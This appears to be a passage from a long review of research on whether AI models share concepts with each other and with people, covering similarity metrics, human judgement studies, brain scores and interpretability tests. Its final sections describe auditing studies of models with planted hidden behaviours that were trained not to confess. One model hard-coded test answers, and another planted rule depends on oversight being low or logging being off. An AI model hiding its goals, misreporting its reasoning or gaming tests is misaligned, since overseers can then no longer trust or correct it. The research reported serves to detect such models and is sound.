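Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places and found that models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks were also more alike. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia, giving the image to the vision model and its caption to the language model. For each pair of models, they measured how much the lists of ten nearest neighbours overlapped between every layer of one and every layer of the other, and reported the highest value. Better language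 models scored higher, up to 0.16, which means the lists shared an average of 1.6 of their ten items. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They defended switching to a different score by saying that the exact similarity a model assigns to unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

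They suggest several causes of convergence. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger models can get closer to the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical model based on how often observations occur together. The pointwise mutual information of observations a and b is

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If 1% of scenes contain a diamond, 2% contain a pedestal and 0.5% contain both, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between diamonds and pedestals is log₂(0.005/(0.01 × 0.02)) = log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occur close together from those that don't. Huh and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, the inner product of two observations' representations in such a network equals their PMI plus a constant. If every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and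 no two events share either, images and captions have the same PMIs. Under these conditions, networks trained on images and networks trained on captions will learn the same similarities.

Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues concede that a picture can't easily convey a belief in free speech. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, add that the PMIs of billions of items may not fit into the few thousand numbers a network uses for each item, and that PMIs may differ between datasets. For example, a jeweller's photographs show diamonds with pedestals, while a geologist's show them with rock. Both collections show the same world, but networks trained on them would have different targets. According to the argument, then, networks should converge on the statistics of a dataset, which could come from the world or from whoever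 collected the data.

### What unrelated networks would score

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can look more alike by chance. One reason is width, the number of activations in a layer. The chance level of CKA is √(r_A r_B)/(n − 1), where n is the number of items and r_A and r_B are the effective numbers of directions in which each layer's activations vary. With 1,024 items, two unrelated layers would score about 0.05 if each varied equally in 50 directions, and about 0.20 if each varied equally in 200. The chance level of neighbour overlap depends only on n and the number of neighbours compared, k.

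The other reason is that reporting the best pair of layers favours deeper networks, which have more pairs to choose from. A network with 24 layers and one with 32, for example, have 768 pairs.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions among the images and recompute the best score over all pairs of layers. They repeat this a few hundred times and find a threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. An observed score s then becomes (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c.

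Gröger and colleagues applied this correction, called calibration, to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original experiment. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

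Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 images, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be only loosely related, because the collection contains nothing closer. In a much larger collection, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model might pick a caption that mentions the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection to 15 million items, and the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap fell much less between models of the same kind. Between vision and language models, it stayed stable only when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

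In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the fall to measuring at a finer scale. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among a million items than among a thousand. But when they increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while copies of one language model trained from different seeds agreed almost as well as before. The fine-scale disagreement between vision and language models is therefore real, which matters for the vault because a diamond and a flawless fake belong to the same broad category.

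### Trees, distances and layers

Gröger and colleagues compared a local score that ignores distances with global scores that use them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, and adds a global score that ignores distances. The new score is the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items.

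After calibration, this score also rose with the models' ability. You and colleagues then gave less weight to a shared link if the models disagreed about its length. At one setting, a 10% difference in length cut a link's weight to about 39%. The neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. Some fall was inevitable, but the rise with ability also weakened as the requirement became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

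The six items above show a weakness in the global half of this conclusion. Model A's tree links the diamond to the ruby, the ruby to the cat, the cat to the dog, the dog to the bus and the bus to the lorry. Model B's tree shares only the three links between nearest neighbours. The other two links, which are longer and determine the overall arrangement, differ. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always links every item to its nearest neighbour, provided no two distances are equal. In their comparisons of vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the trees shared. The other links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched better in larger models.

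They also challenged the calibration, because the threshold from shuffling mostly reflects the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers with the best real score. Suppose the best pair of layers has a CKA of 0.40 for a small language model and 0.50 for a large one, and the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.30. The calibrated scores are (0.40 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.33 and (0.50 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.29, so the smaller model scores higher after calibration.

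Shi and colleagues measured this effect in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA with vision models. A correlation of 1 means larger models always score higher, and −1 means they always score lower.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
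| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they used the middle layer or the last layer instead of the best one, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They therefore consider it an open question whether models converge globally. Their evidence is thin for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, with only three sizes each. The order of the steps can't be the whole explanation, because the LLaMA-1 trend also reversed when they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best, contrary to their prediction.

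Researchers dispute how much models agree and whether they agree more as they improve. Models certainly agree to some extent, since all 204 pairs in tests by You and colleagues scored significantly above chance on both neighbours and trees.

### Translation without a dictionary

If two models represent the world in similar ways, it might be possible to translate between them without being told which items correspond. Jha and colleagues did this in 2025 for embeddings, the lists of numbers that models assign to texts or images. Koepke and colleagues say the method relies on cycle consistency, the requirement that translating an embedding into the other model's space and back should return the original. They caution that work of this kind succeeds in restricted settings and has not scaled to realistic collections. For example, another group matched images to words using standard sets of 100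 categories.

A correct round trip is weak evidence by itself. A translator that swaps "cat" with "dog" on the way out and swaps them again on the way back returns the original. A method can rule this out only if cats and dogs relate differently to everything else and the method uses those relations. On the turntable with cameras at the north and south windows, exchanging north with south and east with west would preserve all the relations, so no method that relies on them could detect the error.

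Bangachev and colleagues investigated whether the agreement comes from linear structure in the activations, with each object represented as a weighted sum of directions for its attributes. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of 30 representations from vision, language and combined models. The sparse features usually agreed more across models than the original activations did, especially between images and text. This result is compatible with the finding that sparse autoencoders trained on one model from different seeds often find different features, because two sets of features can divide up the same region differently and still produce matching neighbour lists.

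Models may also use their representations in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigns each word the direction in a network's activations that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly aligned the directions in language models with those in vision models. When the researchers rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to a vision–language model's activations for part of an image, the model's output named a different object there.

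This is better evidence than a similarity score because it concerns particular words, and a wrong translation probably would not have had the right effect. But the two models are not fully independent, because a vision–language model has learned from human text.

### From agreement to correctness

Agreement between models is evidence that a concept reflects the world only if the models would be less likely to agree when it doesn't. Suppose a researcher thinks a concept is equally likely to come from the world or from habits in the training data. If models would share it 90% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, finding that they share it raises the probability that it comes from the world from 50% to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) = 53%. If the models had learned from unrelated data, so that they would share a habit only 10% of the time, the probability would rise to 90%.

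Most models in these studies learned from photographs that people took and text that people wrote. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones, and that agreement was higher when both models had seen more data. This could be because the models copy the same human habits, or because they are learning about the world and make fewer errors with more examples. In either case, agreement is least informative about rare events, such as a theft concealed by a normal-looking picture.

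Training models on different data is one way to separate the explanations. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used a simple learned layer to connect the early layers of a network trained on photographs of objects to the later layers of one trained on photographs of places. The combined network still worked well. This is evidence that agreement between models doesn't depend on one particular dataset, but people took both sets of photographs. Some of the 78 vision models Huh and colleagues studied were trained on synthetic images, but the analysis grouped models by ability, not by training data, so it doesn't show how well these models agreed with the others.

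Models may also agree because they share an architecture. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments. The predictors had the same design but received images through different encoders, which were networks already trained on images. Most of the encoders were transformers, and one was a ResNet, an older convolutional design. Over ten rounds of training, the predictors with transformer encoders generally came to resemble a reference predictor that also had a transformer encoder, while the predictor with the ResNet did not.

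Poor performance doesn't fully explain the ResNet version's weaker resemblance to the reference. In the maze, it succeeded 76% of the time, while three versions with larger encoders from the reference's own family succeeded 72% to 74% of the time but resembled the reference much more closely. The encoders also had different training objectives, so architecture may not be the only cause. The predictors did not simply copy the similarity between their encoders, since their agreement usually fell below the encoders' at first and often rose again with training.

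Models with different data and designs could still agree because their data come through human senses or instruments designed around them. Huh and colleagues report that the distances between colours are roughly the same in human perception, in a model of which colours occur together in images, and in language models, and they take this as evidence of convergence. But ordinary cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of colour receptor, and people write about the colours they can see. A model trained on images from a sensor for infrared and ultraviolet light might arrange the same objects differently. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the related bias that researchers often want AI systems to resemble people and may keep the designs that do.

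A better experiment would use simulated worlds whose contents the researcher knows. One network could receive infrared images of a room and another the readings of scales under its floor. The networks would have different architectures and no earlier training on human data. Their inputs would still need to share some information, since scales can't detect colour, for example. As a control, the researcher would train the same two architectures on two worlds with unrelated structures, then compare them on the same test scenes. Agreement that disappears in the control probably comes from the shared world, while agreement that is equally strong there probably comes from the networks' design. Networks with random weights could also serve as a control and would take less computation, but they don't reveal biases that appear only during training.

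Even a perfect agreement score would not show whether both networks track the diamond or what an observer would believe about it, because of the disjunction problem that Landau and Keren raise. An average over many items can also hide the important cases. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a hidden theft, two models could disagree completely about that photograph's neighbours and their average score would fall by only about a thousandth of a point.

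### Choices to fix in advance

A researcher who wants to find agreement has many ways to get it. The table shows how much a single choice can change the results of published comparisons between vision and language models. The figures for datasets and ability tests come from *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026), those for neighbours and collection size from Koepke and colleagues, and those for preprocessing from Shi and colleagues.

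| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Wikipedia captions: best overlap 0.14 | Detailed human descriptions: above 0.3 |
| Number of neighbours | Ten: overlap 0.135 | One: 0.058 |
| Size of collection | 1,024 items: overlap 0.135 | 15 million: 0.008 |
| Preprocessing | Extreme activations cut off: CKA rises with size (0.70) | Left in: CKA falls with size (−1.00) |
| Test of ability | Science questions: correlation with overlap 0.73 | Mathematics problems: no significant correlation |

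Choosing among such options after seeing the results makes false findings likely. If 20 independent analyses each have a 5% chance of producing a false trend, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Trying several scores and reporting the best one is also open to Newman's objection to relations chosen after the fact.

Before comparing models, the researcher should therefore fix the score, the items, the number of neighbours as a share of the collection, the preprocessing and the layers, and decide which result would count against convergence. Using one layer at a set depth avoids searching for the best pair. If the claim concerns the best layer, the shuffled comparison has to repeat the same search, and the researcher should report the score before and after calibration. Calibration has less effect on a version of CKA that corrects for its chance level, changing its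 trend by at most 0.06 in Shi and colleagues' four families.

Scores also need reference points. On the Wikipedia data, Herbst and colleagues found that the highest score between a vision model and a language model was 0.143, while two models of the same kind reached about 0.5. On more detailed captions, some pairs of models with no joint training scored higher than CLIP, a model trained specifically to match images with text. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more useful match.

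Shi and colleagues recorded many of their predictions before running the experiments and published both the failures and the successes. For example, they predicted that calibration would weaken the CKA trend in Pythia by a set amount, and it did not. Checking several options also takes little compute, since Herbst and colleagues' experiments fit on a single A100 processor.

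## Agreement with human judgements

Two networks can share a concept that no person has, so comparing models with each other can't show that their concepts match human ones. To check that, researchers have to decide which human concept they mean and how to measure it. Psychologists can't observe concepts directly, so they infer them from behaviour. They ask people to list an object's features, rate how alike two objects are, or choose between objects.

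These methods can give different results. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared all three. Similarities estimated from a language model's choices accounted for 82% of the variation in distances based on people's feature lists, but 69% of the variation in distances based on their ratings of pairs. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) also cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's evidence from 1977 that people's similarity judgements depend on context and on direction, so that A can seem more like B than B seems like A. Distance in a space is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this asymmetry.

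### Choosing the odd one out

Many recent comparisons use the odd-one-out task. A person sees three objects, such as the suit, flamingo and car in *VICE* (2022), and picks the one least like the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

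The main collection of such judgements, THINGS, covers 1,854 objects, which can form about 1.06 billion triplets. As Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, 12,340 people judged about 4.7 million triplets, or 0.44% of the total. To predict the rest, researchers give each object a list of numbers and multiply two objects' lists entry by entry. The sum of the products is the similarity S of the two objects. The probability that someone picks a as the odd one out from a, b and c is then

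P(a) = exp(S_bc) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)]

A program adjusts the numbers to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, while keeping most of the numbers near zero. Suppose one number stands for "food" and another for "drink". The tomato has the values (1, 0), milk and wine have (1, 1), and the table has (0, 0). When the third object is the table, the tomato and milk have a similarity of 1 and the other pairs have 0, so the probability that people pair the tomato with milk is e/(e + 2), or 58%. When the third object is wine, the same values give a probability of e/(2e + e²), or 21%, because milk and wine have a similarity of 2.

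Even a perfect space could not predict every choice, because people disagree. To measure how much, researchers had 30 people judge the same 1,000 triplets. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) compared each person's answer with the most common answer among the other 29 and found that they matched 67.8% of the time, a figure researchers call the noise ceiling. Guessing would match a third of the time.

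### Models compared with people

Du and colleagues gave the THINGS triplets to GPT-3.5 as descriptions of the objects and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as photographs. They built a 66-dimensional space from each model's choices and compared it with a space of the same size built from people's choices. For Gemini, 42 of the 66 dimensions correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, and for GPT-3.5, 31 did. All three spaces had dimensions for animals, food and technology. Neither model's space had the human dimensions for red or black, and Gemini's insect dimension merged the human dimensions for animals and for disgusting things.

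This comparison is more useful than a single similarity score because it shows which concepts match. The threshold is lenient, though, since a correlation of 0.4 means that one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. Du and colleagues also report that Gemini's space reached 85.9% of the noise ceiling, but that figure measures how well the space predicts Gemini's own choices, not people's. Both models are now old. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a later study of about 4,442 words, found that language models matched people least on features tied to the senses and movement, which fits the gap in colour concepts.

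Models and people may draw the same boundaries around a category and still organise its members differently. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested more than 40 language models on 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They grouped the items by each model's internal representations and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layers. People also consider some members of a category more typical than others, such as a robin compared with a penguin, but the models' representations reflected these judgements only weakly. For most models, the correlation between people's typicality ratings and how close each item was to its category's name inside the model was below 0.2.

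Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress information more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance. Part of their evidence is that the models' groups better balanced the information kept about each item against the spread within each group. This comparison favours the models because the study's sorting method works by minimising that spread. The typicality result doesn't have this problem, but it comes from the models' representations rather than their answers to questions. *Hey, guess what* (2026) asked models about everyday events and found that they mostly disagreed with people about which events are typical. Of 28 combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored above 0.4 on both measures of agreement, where 1 is perfect.

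More capable models don't necessarily match human judgements more closely. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, collected 35,000 triplet judgements from each of 77 open models, using 128 of the THINGS objects. Instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, was the best predictor of a match with people. Some open models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, despite much lower benchmark scores. So a model may resemble people partly because its developers trained it on the kinds of answers people want, and not because it knows more about the world. This evidence is only correlational, since nobody trained the 77 models as a controlled experiment.

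Developers can also train models directly to agree with human judgements. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, fitted one vision model to the THINGS judgements, used it to label a much larger set of image triplets, and trained other vision models on the labels. They tested these models on new judgements from 473 people. On triplets of broadly different things, the original models matched the most common human answer 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained models 66% to 69%. A typical person matched the majority of the others 62% of the time, less often than the retrained models did.

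Retraining also improved the models' ability to classify images from a single example in 32 of 40 tests. Before retraining, one model placed lizards close to plants with similar colours and textures. Afterwards, it placed them closer to other animals. These results suggest that human similarity judgements contain useful information about the world. But a high score after such training doesn't show that the model had human concepts beforehand.

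Fitting can mislead in a similar way without retraining, because researchers often apply a linear transformation to a model's activations before comparing them with human choices. Avitan and Golan tested whether the best-scoring model is then the right one. They fitted 20 vision models to human choices and used one of them to generate artificial answers about as inconsistent as people's. They then compared how well all 20 models predicted those answers. Even with 4.2 million triplets for fitting, the model that had generated the answers scored best less than 80% of the time, and with 100,000 it did so less than half the time. Restricting the transformation made the generating model easier to identify but lowered accuracy on human choices. Avitan and Golan recommend testing on images about which the models disagree.

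### Brain recordings

Brain recordings could provide a standard that doesn't depend on what people report. Researchers usually present the same stories or pictures to a model and to a person in a scanner, fit a linear map from the model's activations to the brain's responses, and measure how well it predicts new responses. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 such studies and concluded that they support the idea that brains and models converge. However, one of those studies compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, and found that the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Larger models have more activations, which give the linear map more inputs to predict from.

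Noise limits these scores too. Let σ_s² be the variance of the brain's repeatable response, σ_η² the variance of the noise, and n the number of presentations that researchers average. The highest correlation any model can be expected to reach is

√[σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_η²/n)]

If the noise has four times the variance of the signal, the limit is 0.45 for one presentation and 0.65 for an average of three. Researchers divide a model's score by an estimate of this limit. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual estimates are too low in several settings, which makes models look better than they are. If the true limit is 0.6 but the estimate is 0.5, a score of 0.4 appears to be 80% of the limit when it is actually 67%. One common estimator gives too low a limit when it combines recordings from different people, because it treats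 lasting differences between them as noise.

A person's brain responses and judgements may also favour different mappings. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*, used data from eight people who had arranged 100 images by similarity. The similarities in a person's brain responses had an average correlation of only 0.146 with that person's arrangement. Responses predicted by a model of the same person's brain correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.198, perhaps because they contained less noise. But people with similar predicted responses did not tend to make similar judgements. Until researchers can separate noise from real differences, they should specify whether a mapping is supposed to match brain responses or judgements.

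### One word, several concepts

People may disagree in the odd-one-out task because they answer carelessly or because their concepts differ. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tried to separate these explanations with 1,799 participants, half of whom judged animals and half American politicians. Each participant answered 36 questions about one target, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and saw each question twice. They gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so most were not guessing.

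Marti and colleagues then grouped people who answered alike, using a statistical method that allowed for this inconsistency. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The probability that two random people belonged to the same group was about 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. A separate experiment with yes-or-no questions about features gave similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, for example, but fewer agreed on whether they are graceful.

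Marti and colleagues also report 50% agreement between two random people, with a range from 33% to 62%. These figures can't be simple rates of matching answers, because if a share p of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with a probability of p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%. The groups are therefore better evidence of disagreement than these figures. But even the groups may not reflect different uses of the word, since two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still call the same birds finches.

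Differences of this kind limit the score even a perfect mapping can get. Suppose 68% of people choose one object in a triplet, 20% choose another and 12% choose the third. A mapping that always gives the most common answer will match a random person 68% of the time. A mapping that reproduces one random person's choice will match another person only 0.68² + 0.20² + 0.12² = 52% of the time. The second mapping may have captured a real person's concept and still score lower than the first, which may combine popular answers in a way no single person would.

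One remedy is to test a mapping against one person's repeated answers. If someone repeats 88% of their answers and is equally likely to depart from their settled view on every question, they do so about 6% of the time, so a perfect mapping of their concept could score about 94%. Another remedy is to name the group whose concept the mapping should match. Relying on one reviewer who thinks a mapping looks right is risky because people can overestimate how many others agree with them. Participants in the animal and politician study typically expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did.

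### Cases people can't judge

Nearly all of this evidence concerns things people understand well, such as photographs of ordinary objects. It doesn't cover scenes like the flawless picture in the vault, where a reporter that predicts what people believe agrees with their labels better than a correct reporter does. Training a model to imitate people can also teach it their mistakes. Muttenthaler and colleagues, who trained their models this way, warn that human judgement has flaws and that perfect agreement with it may not be desirable.

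For some concepts, experts or instruments are a better authority than ordinary judgement. *Avoiding Conflict* describes what Putnam called the division of linguistic labour, in which knowledge of words varies with expertise. The owner of the vault can talk about diamonds and leave it to a jeweller to distinguish them from glass. People may disagree about whether a room is warm, but a thermometer gives its temperature. Researchers can therefore test a mapping for "temperature" even inside a furnace, where nobody could judge by touch. Disagreement about warmth also doesn't lower the highest score the mapping can get.

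Measurement settles only some questions about disease. A laboratory test can detect an infection before the patient feels ill, but doctors still have to decide how high blood pressure must be to count as a disease. Experts sometimes disagree about their concepts too, and Marti and colleagues mention disputes among biologists over "species" and "gene". Instruments also work only under certain conditions, and a thief who can fool the camera may be able to fool a scale.

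No instrument measures harm or consent. If a patient agrees to surgery under pressure from relatives, two people who know all the facts may still disagree about whether the patient consented. A court can settle the matter, but only for a particular purpose. In 1893, for example, the United States Supreme Court ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, following the ordinary meaning of the word rather than the botanical one.

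A researcher can test a mapping for "consent" against a hospital's written rules or the judgements of a specified group. If people in the group disagree because they lack information, an investigation may settle the case. If they know the facts and still split 60% "yes" to 40% "no", a mapping that outputs only "yes" matches the majority but hides the disagreement from anyone who has to act on the answer.

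## Planted answers, predictions and interventions

Researchers can plant a concept in a network and test whether a method finds it. Because they know the answer in advance, they avoid disputes over what a concept such as "consent" covers. They can also test whether a mapping helps them predict a network's behaviour, or whether changing the mapped state changes that behaviour as the concept implies. These tests produce scores without requiring agreement on what a concept is.

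### Networks built from a known program

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns readable code into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Researchers can run an interpretability method on the compiled network and compare the result with the code. According to the paper, nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way, and compiled networks are less realistic than trained ones.

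*InterpBench* (2024) trains 85 transformers to follow circuits from compiled transformers, which makes them more like ordinary networks than the compiled ones are. The training swaps activations between inputs and adjusts the network until its output changes as the program's would. *InterpBench* also includes a transformer that follows a simplified version of a circuit researchers had proposed to explain how GPT-2 finds the recipient of a gift in a sentence. A good method should pick out exactly the parts of the network that belong to the planted circuit. But this training puts each step of the program in a chosen part of the network, while ordinary training may spread a step over many parts.

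### Planted features

Researchers can test sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from directions they chose. Korznikov and colleagues, who compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones, also planted 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They gave every autoencoder 3,200 features, set it to use about 20 at a time, and compared each planted direction with the closest learned one.

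When all the planted features were equally common, three of the four designs tested explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which uses the same number of features for every input, recovered 99.9%.

In a more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. The study's formula implies that the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of the activity, so an autoencoder can rebuild much of the data without learning the rest. A feature for tampering with a vault's camera would presumably be rare, so an autoencoder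 could miss it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and made them behave more like real concepts. Some features tended to occur together, and many belonged to hierarchies, as when "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. They scored each learned feature as a detector of the planted feature it matched best. The score, F1, combines the share of its detections that are correct (P) with the share of real occurrences that it detects (R):

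F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best design scored about 0.88, although it rebuilt the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit, which rebuilt them best, was poor at recovering the features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit got better at rebuilding the activations and worse at recovering the features.

Probes trained with labels scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained nearly all the information in a form that a weighted sum could extract, but the autoencoders failed to separate it. The autoencoders were deliberately limited to 4,096 features because autoencoders for real language models are probably too small as well.

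Sparse autoencoders assume that features are directions, and every planted feature in these studies is one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that a design that fails under such conditions has little chance of working on a real model. A design that passes may still fail on a real model, because a real concept may not be a single direction, or may relate to other concepts in ways nobody thought to plant.

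### Models trained to hide something

Planting a behaviour in a language model makes a harder test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all the versions not to confess to it.

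An AI investigator questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if a language model judged that at least one guess described that behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had a helper model write many openings of texts for the model being investigated to continue, and did not look inside that model.

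Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by three to four points.

Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case. The investigator found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without them and in 8 of 16 with them. But it found the scepticism in 15 of 16 runs with the text-continuation tool, so reading the activations was not necessary to find it.

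A failed audit is weak evidence against a mapping, because the failure may be the investigator's. In one audit, the model had learned to write code that passes tests by hard-coding the expected answers. Its autoencoder features included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator saw this feature and kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

Planted secrets may also be easier to find than concepts a model learned through ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the kind of narrow training used to plant secrets changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. Success also depends on how the secret was planted. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

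### Predicting what a model will do

A correct mapping should help someone predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. The test has to compare their predictions with those of a person or program that has access to the same conversations but not the model's internals, because much of a model's behaviour is predictable from what it writes.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* by planting explanations as well as rules. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields of information. A rule might depend on whether oversight is low, whether logging is off and whether the estimated risk is above 70. One group learned to explain its decisions correctly, a second learned no explanations, and a third learned to give a false rule that shared no fields with the real one. A predictor saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then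 forecast the model's other decisions.

When the explanations were correct, asking the model did at least as well as any method that used its internals. When the explanations were missing or false, methods based on gradients raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. A gradient measures how much a small change in one part of the input would change the decision. Sparse autoencoders and two other popular methods gave no reliable benefit. Their outputs mostly reflected which fields were present and their values, not which fields affected the decision.

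Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such tool can add. Let I be the information that the tool's output gives about the model's decision, to someone who already has the earlier decisions, the explanation and the new input. With I measured using natural logarithms, the best possible accuracy rises by at most

√(I/2)

A gain of five points therefore requires I to be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. If the tool only repeats what the conversation already shows, I is zero and the tool can't improve the best possible prediction.

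Tests with planted rules don't show whether the tools help with behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. When the code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it gave the wrong range in 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not, so the cause was names that suggest a range rather than the specific words "max" and "min".

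Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a prediction test. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if by 15 or less. The predictor could also use sparse autoencoders or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of these made its predictions better than reading the conversation alone, for either of the two models tested. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after a night of automated adjustments to the prompts and settings.

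The tools affected individual predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped. One tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

By contrast, *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reported that one of the same tools matched or beat other methods on auditing benchmarks that used models with planted secrets. A tool may be good at reading a secret that narrow training put into a model and still reveal little about why the model does ordinary things.

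A mapping can also predict well while using the wrong concept. Suppose two concepts agree on 95% of inputs and the model's behaviour follows one of them exactly. A mapping that uses the other will be right on about 190 of 200 random inputs, but on none of 200 inputs chosen because the concepts disagree. Renaming the inputs to the code was a test of this second kind, because an explanation based on the arithmetic would have predicted no change.

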